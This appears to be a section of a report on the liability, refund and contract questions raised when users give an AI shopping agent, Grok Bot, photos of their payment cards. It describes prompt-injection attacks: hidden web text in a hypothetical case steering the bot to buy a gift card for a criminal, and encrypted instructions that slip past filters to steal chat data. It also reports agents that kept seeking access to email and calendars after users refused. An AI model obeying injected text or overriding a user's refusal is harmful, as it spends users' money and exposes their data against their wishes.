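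Cursor calls approval cards and automated checks such as Auto Review "aids only", and accepts no liability when they fail to stop something. The customer also agrees to use "appropriate human review" before financial transactions. Someone who sends a card photo and lets the bot choose the seller and pay has arguably skipped that review. By August, SpaceXSI's documentation recommended requiring approval for purchases, as Benzinga noted, so the company could also argue that the user ignored a safeguard.

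The Grok Bot Terms are more favorable to users whose card details leak. The clauses on Agentic Actions do not reduce the provider's obligations regarding personal data, and a photo of a card with the user's name on it is personal data. The user could therefore argue that the provider failed to protect the photo, even if an action by the bot started the leak.

Any compensation might still be small. Cursor's main Terms of Service, which the Grok Bot Terms supplement, cap total liability at $100 or the amount the user paid in the previous six months, whichever is greater. Someone who paid $20 a month could recover at most $120, and someone who paid $200 a month up to $1,200, enough to cover a $600 flight. The cap has no exception for gross negligence, but it applies only as far as the law allows.

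Cursor's terms may forbid users to send the photo. They prohibit data that has special legal protection, such as information regulated by PCI DSS. When Cursor introduced this clause, *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* (Schneider, 2025) interpreted it as a ban on prompts containing payment data. On that interpretation, a user who followed Musk's advice broke the contract, and Cursor could cite the breach to contest a claim.

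Cursor would be in an awkward position if it tried. It wrote the clause more than a year before Grok Bot existed, PCI DSS does not bind people handling their own cards, and Grok Bot now has a Vault for storing cards. A court might well hesitate to let Cursor blame customers for doing what its parent company's chief executive told them to do.

Under another clause, which could matter more, Cursor accepts no liability at all for services it labels as beta. Benzinga reports that Grok Bot launched in beta in August, but it is unclear whether that label still applied in October.

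### If SpaceXSI's consumer terms apply instead

Cursor's terms are the more likely contract for someone who uses Grok Bot through a Cursor account. According to ConductAtlas, those terms have expressly applied the Grok Bot Terms to any use of Grok Bot since 4 September. But SpaceXSI's *Third-party bot terms*, which cover bots that other people build and share, refer users to SpaceXSI's own terms of service. Someone who adds a stranger's travel bot may have agreed to both companies' terms, and SpaceXSI accepts no responsibility for what that bot does.

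The result would be similar under the consumer terms. In the version of 27 October, SpaceXSI makes users responsible for Agentic Actions and caps its liability at $100 or the amount the user has paid, whichever is greater. Unlike Cursor's cap, this cap does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. SpaceXSI also disclaims liability for losses from hacking, with the same two exceptions.

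When Musk made his pledge, the 12 October version was in force. The contracting company was SpaceXAI LLC in that version and is SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC in the later one. The cap very probably applied on both dates, because Benzinga described the same cap and exceptions in August.

European consumers get better treatment under these terms. SpaceXSI accepts responsibility for losses it causes that were reasonably foreseeable when the customer signed up. The theft of a card number was arguably foreseeable if the customer signed up after 10 October, when Musk told the public to send card photos. Irish law governs European consumers' contracts, but these customers keep the mandatory consumer protections of their own country.

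A user could lose a claim about a leak by filing too late. Under the consumer terms, a user has one year to bring a federal claim and two years and a day to bring a state claim. Both periods start with the event that led to the dispute, so if a thief first uses a leaked card ten months after the leak, the user may have only two months left to bring a federal claim.

Some users may not be bound by the terms. *Catching Up on X's TOS Formation Cases* (Goldman, 2026) reports that on 22 October, a federal court in California refused to send a dispute over Grok subscriptions to arbitration. The customer, Rose, had created a free Grok account by clicking a button to sign up with email. The court found that the notice about the terms, at the very bottom of the screen, was too easy to miss.

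The ruling helps Grok Bot users only if their own sign-up page had the same flaw, and many signed up through Cursor. A week earlier, a New York court had held a user to X's terms because he had clicked "Got it" on a notice about an update. Goldman doubts that this click amounts to agreement, and thinks the user, who had no lawyer, might have won the point with a competent one. A user who isn't bound by the terms wouldn't be bound by the cap either, but would still need a legal ground for the claim, such as negligence.

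Meta and OpenAI also make users responsible for what their agents do, according to RedUSERS. Birhane (2026) examined the terms of six generative AI services from a European consumer's perspective and found new concerns about responsibility and liability. Grok Bot is unusual because the company's chief executive publicly promised users more generous terms than the contract gives them.

### Could a user enforce Musk's pledge?

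A company can bind itself through a public promise. In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company*, an English case from 1893, a company advertised £100 for anyone who caught influenza after using its product as directed. A customer used it and fell ill. The court held that she had accepted the offer simply by using the product, and it made the company pay.

Musk's reply to the traveller is similar in some ways. He wrote it in public, named the company that would pay, and said it would do so after a mistaken purchase or a leaked card. It was also his second such promise in about seven weeks, which makes it harder to dismiss as a slip. American courts do not enforce offers that no reasonable person would take seriously, such as the offer of a fighter jet in a 1990s Pepsi commercial. But Musk was answering an obvious worry about his product and gave no sign that he was joking.

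However, the smoke ball company had named a sum and announced that it had put £1,000 in a bank to show it was sincere. Musk gave no amount, no deadline and no way to make a claim. The missing amount probably matters least, because courts regularly work out how much money would put someone back where they were. It is harder to know whether "you" meant everyone who uses Grok Bot or only the traveller. A court could also treat the post as a casual boast about a product's quality, which American law generally does not enforce.

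The traveller bought the ticket before Musk replied, so they gave nothing in return for his promise and did not rely on it for that purchase. Someone who read the reply and then sent a card photo for the first time has a stronger case. Texas courts can enforce a promise without a bargain if the person who made it should have expected others to rely on it, and someone was harmed by doing so. That user would have to show that the promise influenced their decision to send the photo. A copy of Musk's reply and a chat history with no earlier card photos would help.

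Musk promised that SpaceX would pay, but users' contract is with a different company. SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock market listing, gives its legal name as Space Exploration Technologies Corp. and lists Musk as chief executive. A chief executive can usually bind a company in its ordinary business, so Musk's authority to make the promise is unlikely to be the main obstacle to enforcing it. Musk also uses X for this kind of announcement. Axios reported that in July he used it to commit SpaceXAI to deleting data that Grok Build had uploaded.

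The distinction between SpaceX and SpaceXSI could help the user. SpaceXSI's consumer terms of 27 October exclude "statements or comments" by its employees or representatives from the agreement. The user could reply that SpaceX, the parent company, made a separate promise that was never part of that agreement. SpaceXSI could answer that Musk also represented it, since Axios described him in July as SpaceXAI's chief executive. The clause may not have been in the 12 October version, and it matters much less if Cursor's terms apply.

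Even if a user proved that the pledge was binding, the liability caps might still limit what they could recover. Both caps also protect affiliated companies, so SpaceX could argue that it owes no more than $100 or the fees paid. The user's best argument is that a specific promise to make customers whole would be meaningless if capped at $100. This is a good argument, but it is uncertain whether a Texas court would accept it.

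SpaceX had not confirmed the pledge when RedUSERS asked in mid-October, and Jornal 24 Horas found no reports of anyone receiving compensation, though it was too soon to expect many payouts. The consumer terms are stronger evidence. SpaceXSI updated them twelve days after Musk's reply, but they still made users responsible for Agentic Actions and did not mention compensation for bad purchases.

Musk's companies have been slow to keep at least one smaller promise. Bloomberg's *XAI Fails to Pay Staff $420 for Giving Their Tax Returns* (2026) reports that xAI offered employees $420 each for their tax returns, to use as training data, and had not paid them two months later. This is weak evidence about how SpaceX would treat customers, because their complaints would be public and they could quote Musk's own words.

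For a $600 flight, the legal argument may matter less than whether SpaceX chooses to pay. Few people would sue in Texas over that amount, and the consumer terms bar users from joining a class action. SpaceX could easily afford to refund a few hundred tickets, and refusing the first well-documented claim would embarrass Musk. It might be less generous if thousands of cards leaked at once.

### What the law makes banks refund

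Cardholders have firmer rights against their banks. The limits below apply to unauthorised payments, roughly those the cardholder did not agree to. Many banks and card networks voluntarily promise to refund the whole amount.

| Card | Most the customer usually has to bear | When the customer can lose more |
|---|---|---|
| US credit card | $50, or nothing if the thief used only the details on the card to buy online | If the cardholder had given the spender authority to use the card |
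| US debit card | $50 if the customer reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning of it, $500 if later | If the customer does not report a theft within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it |
| UK card | £35 | After fraud or gross negligence by the customer, with exceptions |
| EU card | €50 | After fraud or gross negligence by the customer, with exceptions |

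The credit card rule comes from the Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z, which implements it. According to the official commentary on Regulation Z, a bank may charge the $50 only if it had a way to identify the person using the card. A card number, expiry date and security code typed into a website do not identify the person who typed them, so the amount can fall to zero.

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E cover American debit cards. It is debatable whether their $50 and $500 limits on the customer's liability apply when a thief has copied the number but the customer still has the card. The 60-day reporting deadline applies either way. A customer who misses it can lose whatever the thief takes between the deadline and the report, so anyone who has sent the bot a photo of a debit card should read every statement.

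An American bank cannot use a customer's carelessness as a reason to refuse a refund. Under the commentary on Regulation E, even writing the PIN on a debit card does not increase what the customer owes. Sending a card photo to an AI agent is hardly more careless, so it should not either.

British and European rules do take serious carelessness into account. The EU's payment services directive describes gross negligence as a significant degree of carelessness, and gives the example of keeping the credentials for a payment next to the card, where others can easily find them. A bank could compare this to leaving a photo of the card number and security code in a chat for months.

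The bank has to prove gross negligence, and it would probably fail in most cases. People have to give their card details to strangers whenever they shop online, and the code printed on a card is much less secret than a PIN. The customer also sent the photo to a well-known company whose owner had recommended doing so. A customer who sent the bot a banking password or a one-time code as well would be in a much weaker position.

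Gross negligence by the customer may not matter for most online theft. If a European or British bank fails to ask for strong authentication when required, such as approval in an app, the customer bears no loss unless they acted fraudulently. Britain also generally protects customers when someone else uses their card details to buy online, even if the customer was grossly negligent.

### Is a purchase by your own agent "unauthorised"?

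Under US credit card rules, a payment is unauthorised only if someone other than the cardholder made it without "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder got no benefit from it. Apparent authority means the cardholder's own behaviour made the spender look authorised. Debit card rules are similar, but a payment also doesn't count as unauthorised if the customer gave the person who made it the card or another means of access.

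Regulators wrote these rules with relatives and colleagues in mind. If a man gives his brother a credit card to buy groceries and the brother buys a television, the man owes the bank for the television. He remains liable for his brother's purchases until he tells the bank that his brother may no longer use the card. If a bank treated Grok Bot like the brother, the user would have to pay for everything the bot bought, including things the user hadn't asked for.

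Grok Bot is software and not a legal person, so a bank could also treat it as a tool. On that view, the cardholder made the purchase using the bot, just as they would have if a browser had autofilled the wrong date. On either view, the user loses when the bot simply makes a mistake.

Under British law, a credit card customer is not liable for spending by another person who was not acting as the customer's "agent". Parliament chose that word in 1974, when it could only have meant a human or a company, and it is unsettled how courts would apply it to an AI agent.

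### Case 1: the bot books the wrong date

Suppose a user asks for a $600 flight on Friday 13 November and the bot books Friday the 20th. The user notices the next morning.

If the bot misreads the user's calendar and books the wrong flight, the bank will probably refuse a refund. The user gave the bot a card to buy a flight, and the airline is ready to provide the one it ordered and could not have known about the mistake. It makes sense to try the airline first. For tickets bought directly from an airline at least a week before departure, American rules require the airline to offer either free cancellation within 24 hours or a free 24-hour hold before payment.

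The contract doesn't help the customer either. Cursor's terms make the customer responsible for unintended actions, and one misread date is very unlikely to count as gross negligence.

Musk's pledge matters most here, because booking the wrong date after a clear instruction is plainly a mistake with a purchase. The amount owed is open to argument. If the airline charges $150 to change the ticket and the right flight costs $90 more, SpaceX could argue that it owes only the $150, because the user would have paid the higher fare anyway. If the airline allows no changes, the user loses the full $600.

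### Case 2: the card number leaks and a stranger uses it

In this case the bot books the right flight, but someone later gets the card number and buys $2,000 of electronics with it.

The bank should refund nearly all of this, and handing the card to Grok Bot makes little difference. The user gave the bot, not the thief, permission to spend, and got no benefit from the electronics. An American credit card customer should owe nothing. With a debit card, the money leaves the user's account immediately, and the bank can generally take ten business days to investigate before it has to return it, at least provisionally. Rent or other payments may bounce in the meantime.

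After the refund, the shop that sold the electronics or the bank that issued the card usually bears the loss, so Musk's promise to cover leaked cards may cost SpaceX very little. The user is left mostly with inconvenience, plus any late fees.

The pledge would matter to a debit card user who missed the 60-day deadline, or to a European customer whose bank successfully argued that the customer had been grossly negligent. Either would have to trace the leak to Grok Bot, which would be difficult.

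A user claiming under the contract has the same problem of proof. If the user can show that thieves took the photo from stored chats, the clauses on Agentic Actions do not clearly apply, because the bot did not commit the break-in. The provider's obligations on personal data would then support a claim, up to the cap. If the bot itself posted the card number in the wrong place, as it did with Shane Mac's balances, the company could call that an Agentic Action. The user would rely on the sentence that preserves the provider's obligations on personal data, and it is unsettled which provision would prevail.

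### Case 3: injected text makes the bot buy something else

Suppose that while the bot is looking for the $600 flight, hidden text on a web page makes it buy a $600 gift card from a real retailer and send the code to a criminal, without leaking the credit card number.

Either the bank or the user could reasonably win this dispute. The bank could treat it like the case of the brother and the television, because the user gave the bot the card, the bot exceeded its instructions, and the retailer delivered what it sold. But the user got no benefit, and the person behind the purchase was a criminal with no authority. Regulation E treats a payment as unauthorised if a thief obtained the means of access from the customer through fraud, and deceiving the customer's agent seems much like deceiving the customer. However, the criminal never held the card details and only caused the bot to use them.

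The user's case is weaker if they tapped "yes" when the bank asked for approval. The bank's app normally shows the retailer's name and the amount, so the bank can say the user agreed to that payment.

Under the Grok Bot Terms, the user is responsible for the purchase even though they did not intend or authorise it, and Cursor disclaims liability when Auto Review fails to stop an action. Gross negligence is easier to argue here than in the first case, because the injection flaw Profero reported suggests the company knew of at least one danger and left it in place. But the user would have to prove that the criminal exploited that flaw and that it directly caused the loss.

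Read fairly, Musk's pledge probably covers the gift card, because the bot made a purchase it should not have made. SpaceX could object that a criminal caused the loss and that Musk meant only the bot's own errors. That objection would be weak, because the bot is supposed to distinguish its user's instructions from a stranger's, but Musk's wording does not rule it out.

If the injected text had sent the bot to a fake travel agency instead, the user would have a simpler claim. American credit card customers can dispute a charge for something that never arrived, normally by writing to the bank within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge. In Britain, the card company shares the seller's liability for many credit card purchases costing more than £100. The user can make either claim even while accepting that the bot was authorised to buy the ticket, because the complaint is that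 there was no flight.

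## How security commentators, payment firms and merchants reacted

Musk's advice to send Grok Bot a card photo drew many jokes within days, but much less comment from people who secure or process payments. Amazon reportedly began blocking the bot that week, and United Airlines announced a ban on personal AI agents a month later, though United's reasons had little to do with card photos. Researchers could show how a leak might happen, and merchants could see what agents did on their own sites, but none of these outsiders could look inside SpaceXSI's systems to find out whether the traveller's card details had leaked.

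### Warnings from security specialists

On 25 August, more than six weeks before Musk's advice, Arntz (2026) warned about prompt injection attacks on Grok in *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more*, a post for the security company Malwarebytes. These attacks hide their instructions in encrypted text. A filter that looks for suspicious wording can miss these instructions, but a capable model may decode and follow them. As the title indicates, the attacker could get the user's chat, which is where a card photo would be.

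The warning concerned the Grok assistant, not Grok Bot. It also appears to describe the same attack that Adversa's researcher found, so it should not count as a second piece of evidence.

Another danger is that an agent may keep trying to do something the user has refused to allow. קאהאן reports that in recent Israeli research on Grok, AI agents tried to get into users' email and calendars even after the users had refused. The research was not about cards, but if Grok Bot treated a card the same way, an instruction to use it for one flight only would be weak protection.

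### Jokes from a rival and from the press

Thibault Sottiaux, an OpenAI executive, responded to Musk's advice by saying he might as well just put his card right there. He attached a picture of a made-up card with his name on it, and 凤凰网 reproduced the picture.

The joke exaggerates by equating sending a photo to the bot with publishing it, since far fewer people can open a private chat than can read a post on X. Sottiaux probably knows a lot about how AI agents handle pictures, but his reply did not use that knowledge. OpenAI also competes with SpaceXSI, so he had a reason to make Grok Bot look foolish.

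News sites mostly treated the story as a joke. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Gives Financial Advice* (2026) called the replies hilarious, though it also mentioned privacy warnings and critics who thought the safeguards unclear. That criticism was fair, since SpaceXSI's guides did not explain what happened to a card photo. Marquis's article on Jalopnik, a car news site, included the plea "Please don't let the AI shop for you" in its summary.

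Much of the ridicule concerned the order details in Musk's own screenshot, which was his mistake and not the bot's.

### Banks and payment companies

Few payment companies seem to have commented directly on card photos. Most of what they and their trade press published around that time was about agents in general, and some of it predated Musk's advice. PYMNTS's *Grok Puts the AI Assistant Between Consumers and Their Banks* (2026), for instance, appeared on 28 September and is about linking bank accounts to Grok Bot.

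Bank of America gave one of the firmest warnings, telling customers in early November never to share user IDs and passwords with AI agents, according to *United to block customers from using AI agents, citing cyber threats* (Smalley, 2026). This is hard to read as advice on card photos, because someone with a customer's banking password may be able to see every account and move money between them, while someone with a card number can only try to buy things, and the bank usually has to refund those purchases.

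Stripe had the most direct interest in how Grok Bot pays. Eight days after Musk's advice, *Data* (Konrad, 2026), an article on how AI assistants spend money, listed Grok Bot among the agents that buy through Link, Stripe's wallet. Dan Hill, who runs Link, told Konrad that it powered about 200 agents, but he was not responding to Musk. Stripe has reason to dislike users sending card photos, since each one could mean a purchase that Link does not handle, but it also has reason not to criticise SpaceXSI, a partner, in public.

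Yang's *Stripe's AI Shopping Lead Puts Card Giants on Edge* describes the card networks' unease at Stripe's strong position in agent payments. The networks have not commented publicly on card photos, but Visa and Mastercard have both built systems that let an agent pay without the real card number, which suggests they do not want agents to have it.

### The case for sending the photo

The traveller found the airline's website confusing and was glad to save time. That is a benefit, particularly for people whose poor eyesight or limited English makes such sites hard to use.

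Demand for agents that buy things seems strong. The Chinese financial news agency 财联社 reported in *亚马逊封禁AI代理Grok Bot 马斯克快速回应* (2026) that Paul Graham, co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, argued that people want agents to shop for them and do not currently want to use Amazon's. Graham was discussing Amazon's ban on outside agents, not whether card photos are safe.

Musk's pledge also deserves some credit, even if users may not be able to enforce it. It would make the company pay for the bot's mistakes, and economists would usually want that cost to fall on whoever can fix the problem.

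A rough calculation shows why a sensible person might send the photo. Suppose the bot saves a traveller half an hour compared with booking by hand. After a leak, the traveller would spend three hours replacing the card and updating subscriptions, and the bank would refund any theft. On average, sending the photo then saves time as long as the probability of a leak is below one in six. These figures are invented, but the leak rate would have to be very high for booking by hand to be the better choice.

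Sending a photo compares much less favorably with other ways of giving the bot a card. If a leak would take up three hours of the user's time, and typing the details into a Secure Form takes one minute longer but prevents the leak, the photo is worth sending only if the probability of a leak is below 1 in 180, or about 0.6%. The true probability may well be lower, but it has to cover the whole time the photo stays in the chat, which could be years. A user who sends a debit card also has more to lose than three hours.

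Supporters can also argue that people already type their card numbers into websites and read them to strangers over the phone. The comparison with websites is weaker, because using the bot increases the number of companies that have the card details and doesn't replace any of them.

A travel agent who takes bookings by phone is a much closer comparison. The agent also learns the card number and uses it to pay someone else, and a dishonest one could write it down. It is hard to say that booking this way carries less risk of theft by staff than using Grok Bot.

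In other ways the travel agent is safer. A travel agency that takes card payments must normally follow the card industry's storage rules, and many call centres pause the recording while a customer reads out their card details. A travel agent also would not follow instructions hidden in a web page.

The comparison with booking by phone is a decent argument for letting an agent pay but a poor one for sending it a photo of the card, since a phone booking doesn't normally leave a picture of the card in a chat history.

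### Amazon's reported block on Grok Bot

The evidence that Amazon blocked Grok Bot comes from users. One had mentioned the block by 11 October. 字母榜's *亚马逊，Agent最严厉的父亲* (2026), a Chinese article on Amazon's treatment of agents, reports that on 15 October another user posted a screenshot of a warning from Amazon. Amazon warned that continued access by an unauthorised AI agent broke the conditions of use the customer had accepted. After that, the user's bot could not open Amazon's site.

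The screenshot is consistent with how Amazon was treating other agents, though it could be fake. Amazon had started blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, on 20 September, less than two weeks after Muse launched. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* reports that Amazon planned to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too. Musk's rivalry with Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, is therefore not needed to explain the block.

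Musk told users to have the bot shop on other sites, where it could find lower prices. When a user whose bot handled Amazon returns proposed an "X Shop", Musk replied that his companies could consider starting an Amazon competitor, according to Sakshi Post's *Musk Hints at Amazon Rival After Grok Shopping Bots Are Blocked* (2026). He gave no sign of a plan.

Using a bot to shop at sites other than Amazon may expose the card more. Many Amazon customers already have a card saved there, so a bot needs access to the account but not the card number. At a shop where the user has no account, the bot needs the number, and each new shop is another company that receives it.

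Amazon's published reasons concern Muse, and 财联社 quotes no Amazon statement on Grok Bot. Amazon complained that Meta had not told it about Muse in advance, that Muse did not identify itself as an agent while browsing, and that it seemed to collect and keep customers' account credentials. Meta replied that Muse could not directly see passwords or payment information, which it kept in protected storage.

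The complaint about credentials is a real security concern, though it involves logins, not card numbers. Shops also have a security reason to want agents to identify themselves, because fraud is harder to spot when an agent looks like an ordinary customer.

Amazon spokesperson Lara Hendrickson said that apps which shop for customers should be open about what they are and respect a merchant's decision on whether to take part. In its robots.txt file, Amazon asks the agents of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google by name to stay away, so it seems that an agent cannot get in just by being honest about what it is.

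Amazon also has advertising revenue at stake. It earned $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, and 字母榜 points out that a customer who sends a bot may never see the adverts. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, describes the dispute as part of a wider fight over who controls the relationship with the customer.

Amazon is less strict about its own agent. Its Buy for Me feature buys from other shops' websites, and Bloomberg found that Amazon had listed some independent shops' goods without asking. One stationery shop had to deal with refund requests because Amazon's listing for its small stress balls showed a larger version that the shop didn't sell. Amazon said shops could opt out. It expects others to ask permission first, so its failure to do the same suggests that security isn't its only concern.

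On 13 October Shopify, which runs online shops for other businesses, opened its catalogue of more than a billion products to more AI agents, which can fill a basket and check out through Shopify's payment service, Shop Pay. Shopify benefits when its merchants sell more, whether a person or an agent places the order, so neither its decision nor Amazon's block proves whether agents are safe.

A court ruling in Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity could affect Grok Bot users. Amazon sued over Comet, a Perplexity browser whose assistant can shop, and in March 2026 won an order that kept the assistant out of customers' accounts. A federal appeals court overturned the order in August, reasoning that the user was the one visiting Amazon and the assistant was only a tool.

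That reasoning makes it harder for Amazon to use computer fraud law against SpaceXSI. Amazon can still enforce its conditions of use, which the customer accepted, so a user who keeps sending the bot back may be risking their own account. The ruling did not concern payments, but it could also help a bank argue, in a dispute over a purchase, that the bot was the user's tool.

### United's ban on personal AI agents

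United's announcement of 11 November is more relevant to the traveller's story because it covers booking flights. *United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents* (United Airlines, 2026) says the airline will keep unauthorised personal agents off its website and app, and will also restrict those that book through travel agencies and comparison sites. In *United blocks AI assistants from booking flights*, Jairaj (2026) calls United the first major American airline to take such a clear stand.

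United's statement does not mention Grok Bot or card photos. Its first reason is that sharing account credentials with an AI assistant can expose sensitive information. This applies to someone who gives a bot the password to their United account, which may hold air miles and upcoming trips, but not to someone who books as a guest and gives the bot only a card.

United's warning refers to "account credentials", but Slashdot's *United Airlines Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights On Behalf of Travelers* (2026) quotes a CBS News report that counts payment information among the "credentials" an agent needs. Under that wider definition, the warning would cover a card photo.

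United's second reason, that agents may make unintended purchases, does apply to a booking made with a card photo. United gave no figures for how often this happens, though an airline is well placed to know because it receives the complaints. Figures would have made its case much stronger.

The airline also warned that agents could break federal rules, for example at check-in, where a human has to confirm that the bags contain no banned substances such as explosives. That is a good reason to keep bots from handling check-in, but not from buying tickets.

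United also has commercial reasons. Its statement calls its app "industry-leading" and "award-winning", and an airline that deals with passengers directly can show them seat upgrades and other extras that a bot would skip. Schlappig (2026), in *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"*, doubts that protecting customers is the real motive and notes that the wording is broad enough to cover tools that search for flights payable with miles.

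As a result, the traveller's method may no longer work on United. The airline promised a help page for customers whose agent does something they did not intend, which could be useful to someone whose agent booked a flight for the wrong Friday.

Raj Ananthanpillai, chief executive of the identity verification company Trua, told Smalley that blocking agents "just delays the inevitable". He wants wider use of verified identity tokens, which would let a shop check whose agent it is dealing with. His company could profit from that. The tokens might address Amazon's complaint about agents that hide what they are, but they would not remove a card photo from a chat.
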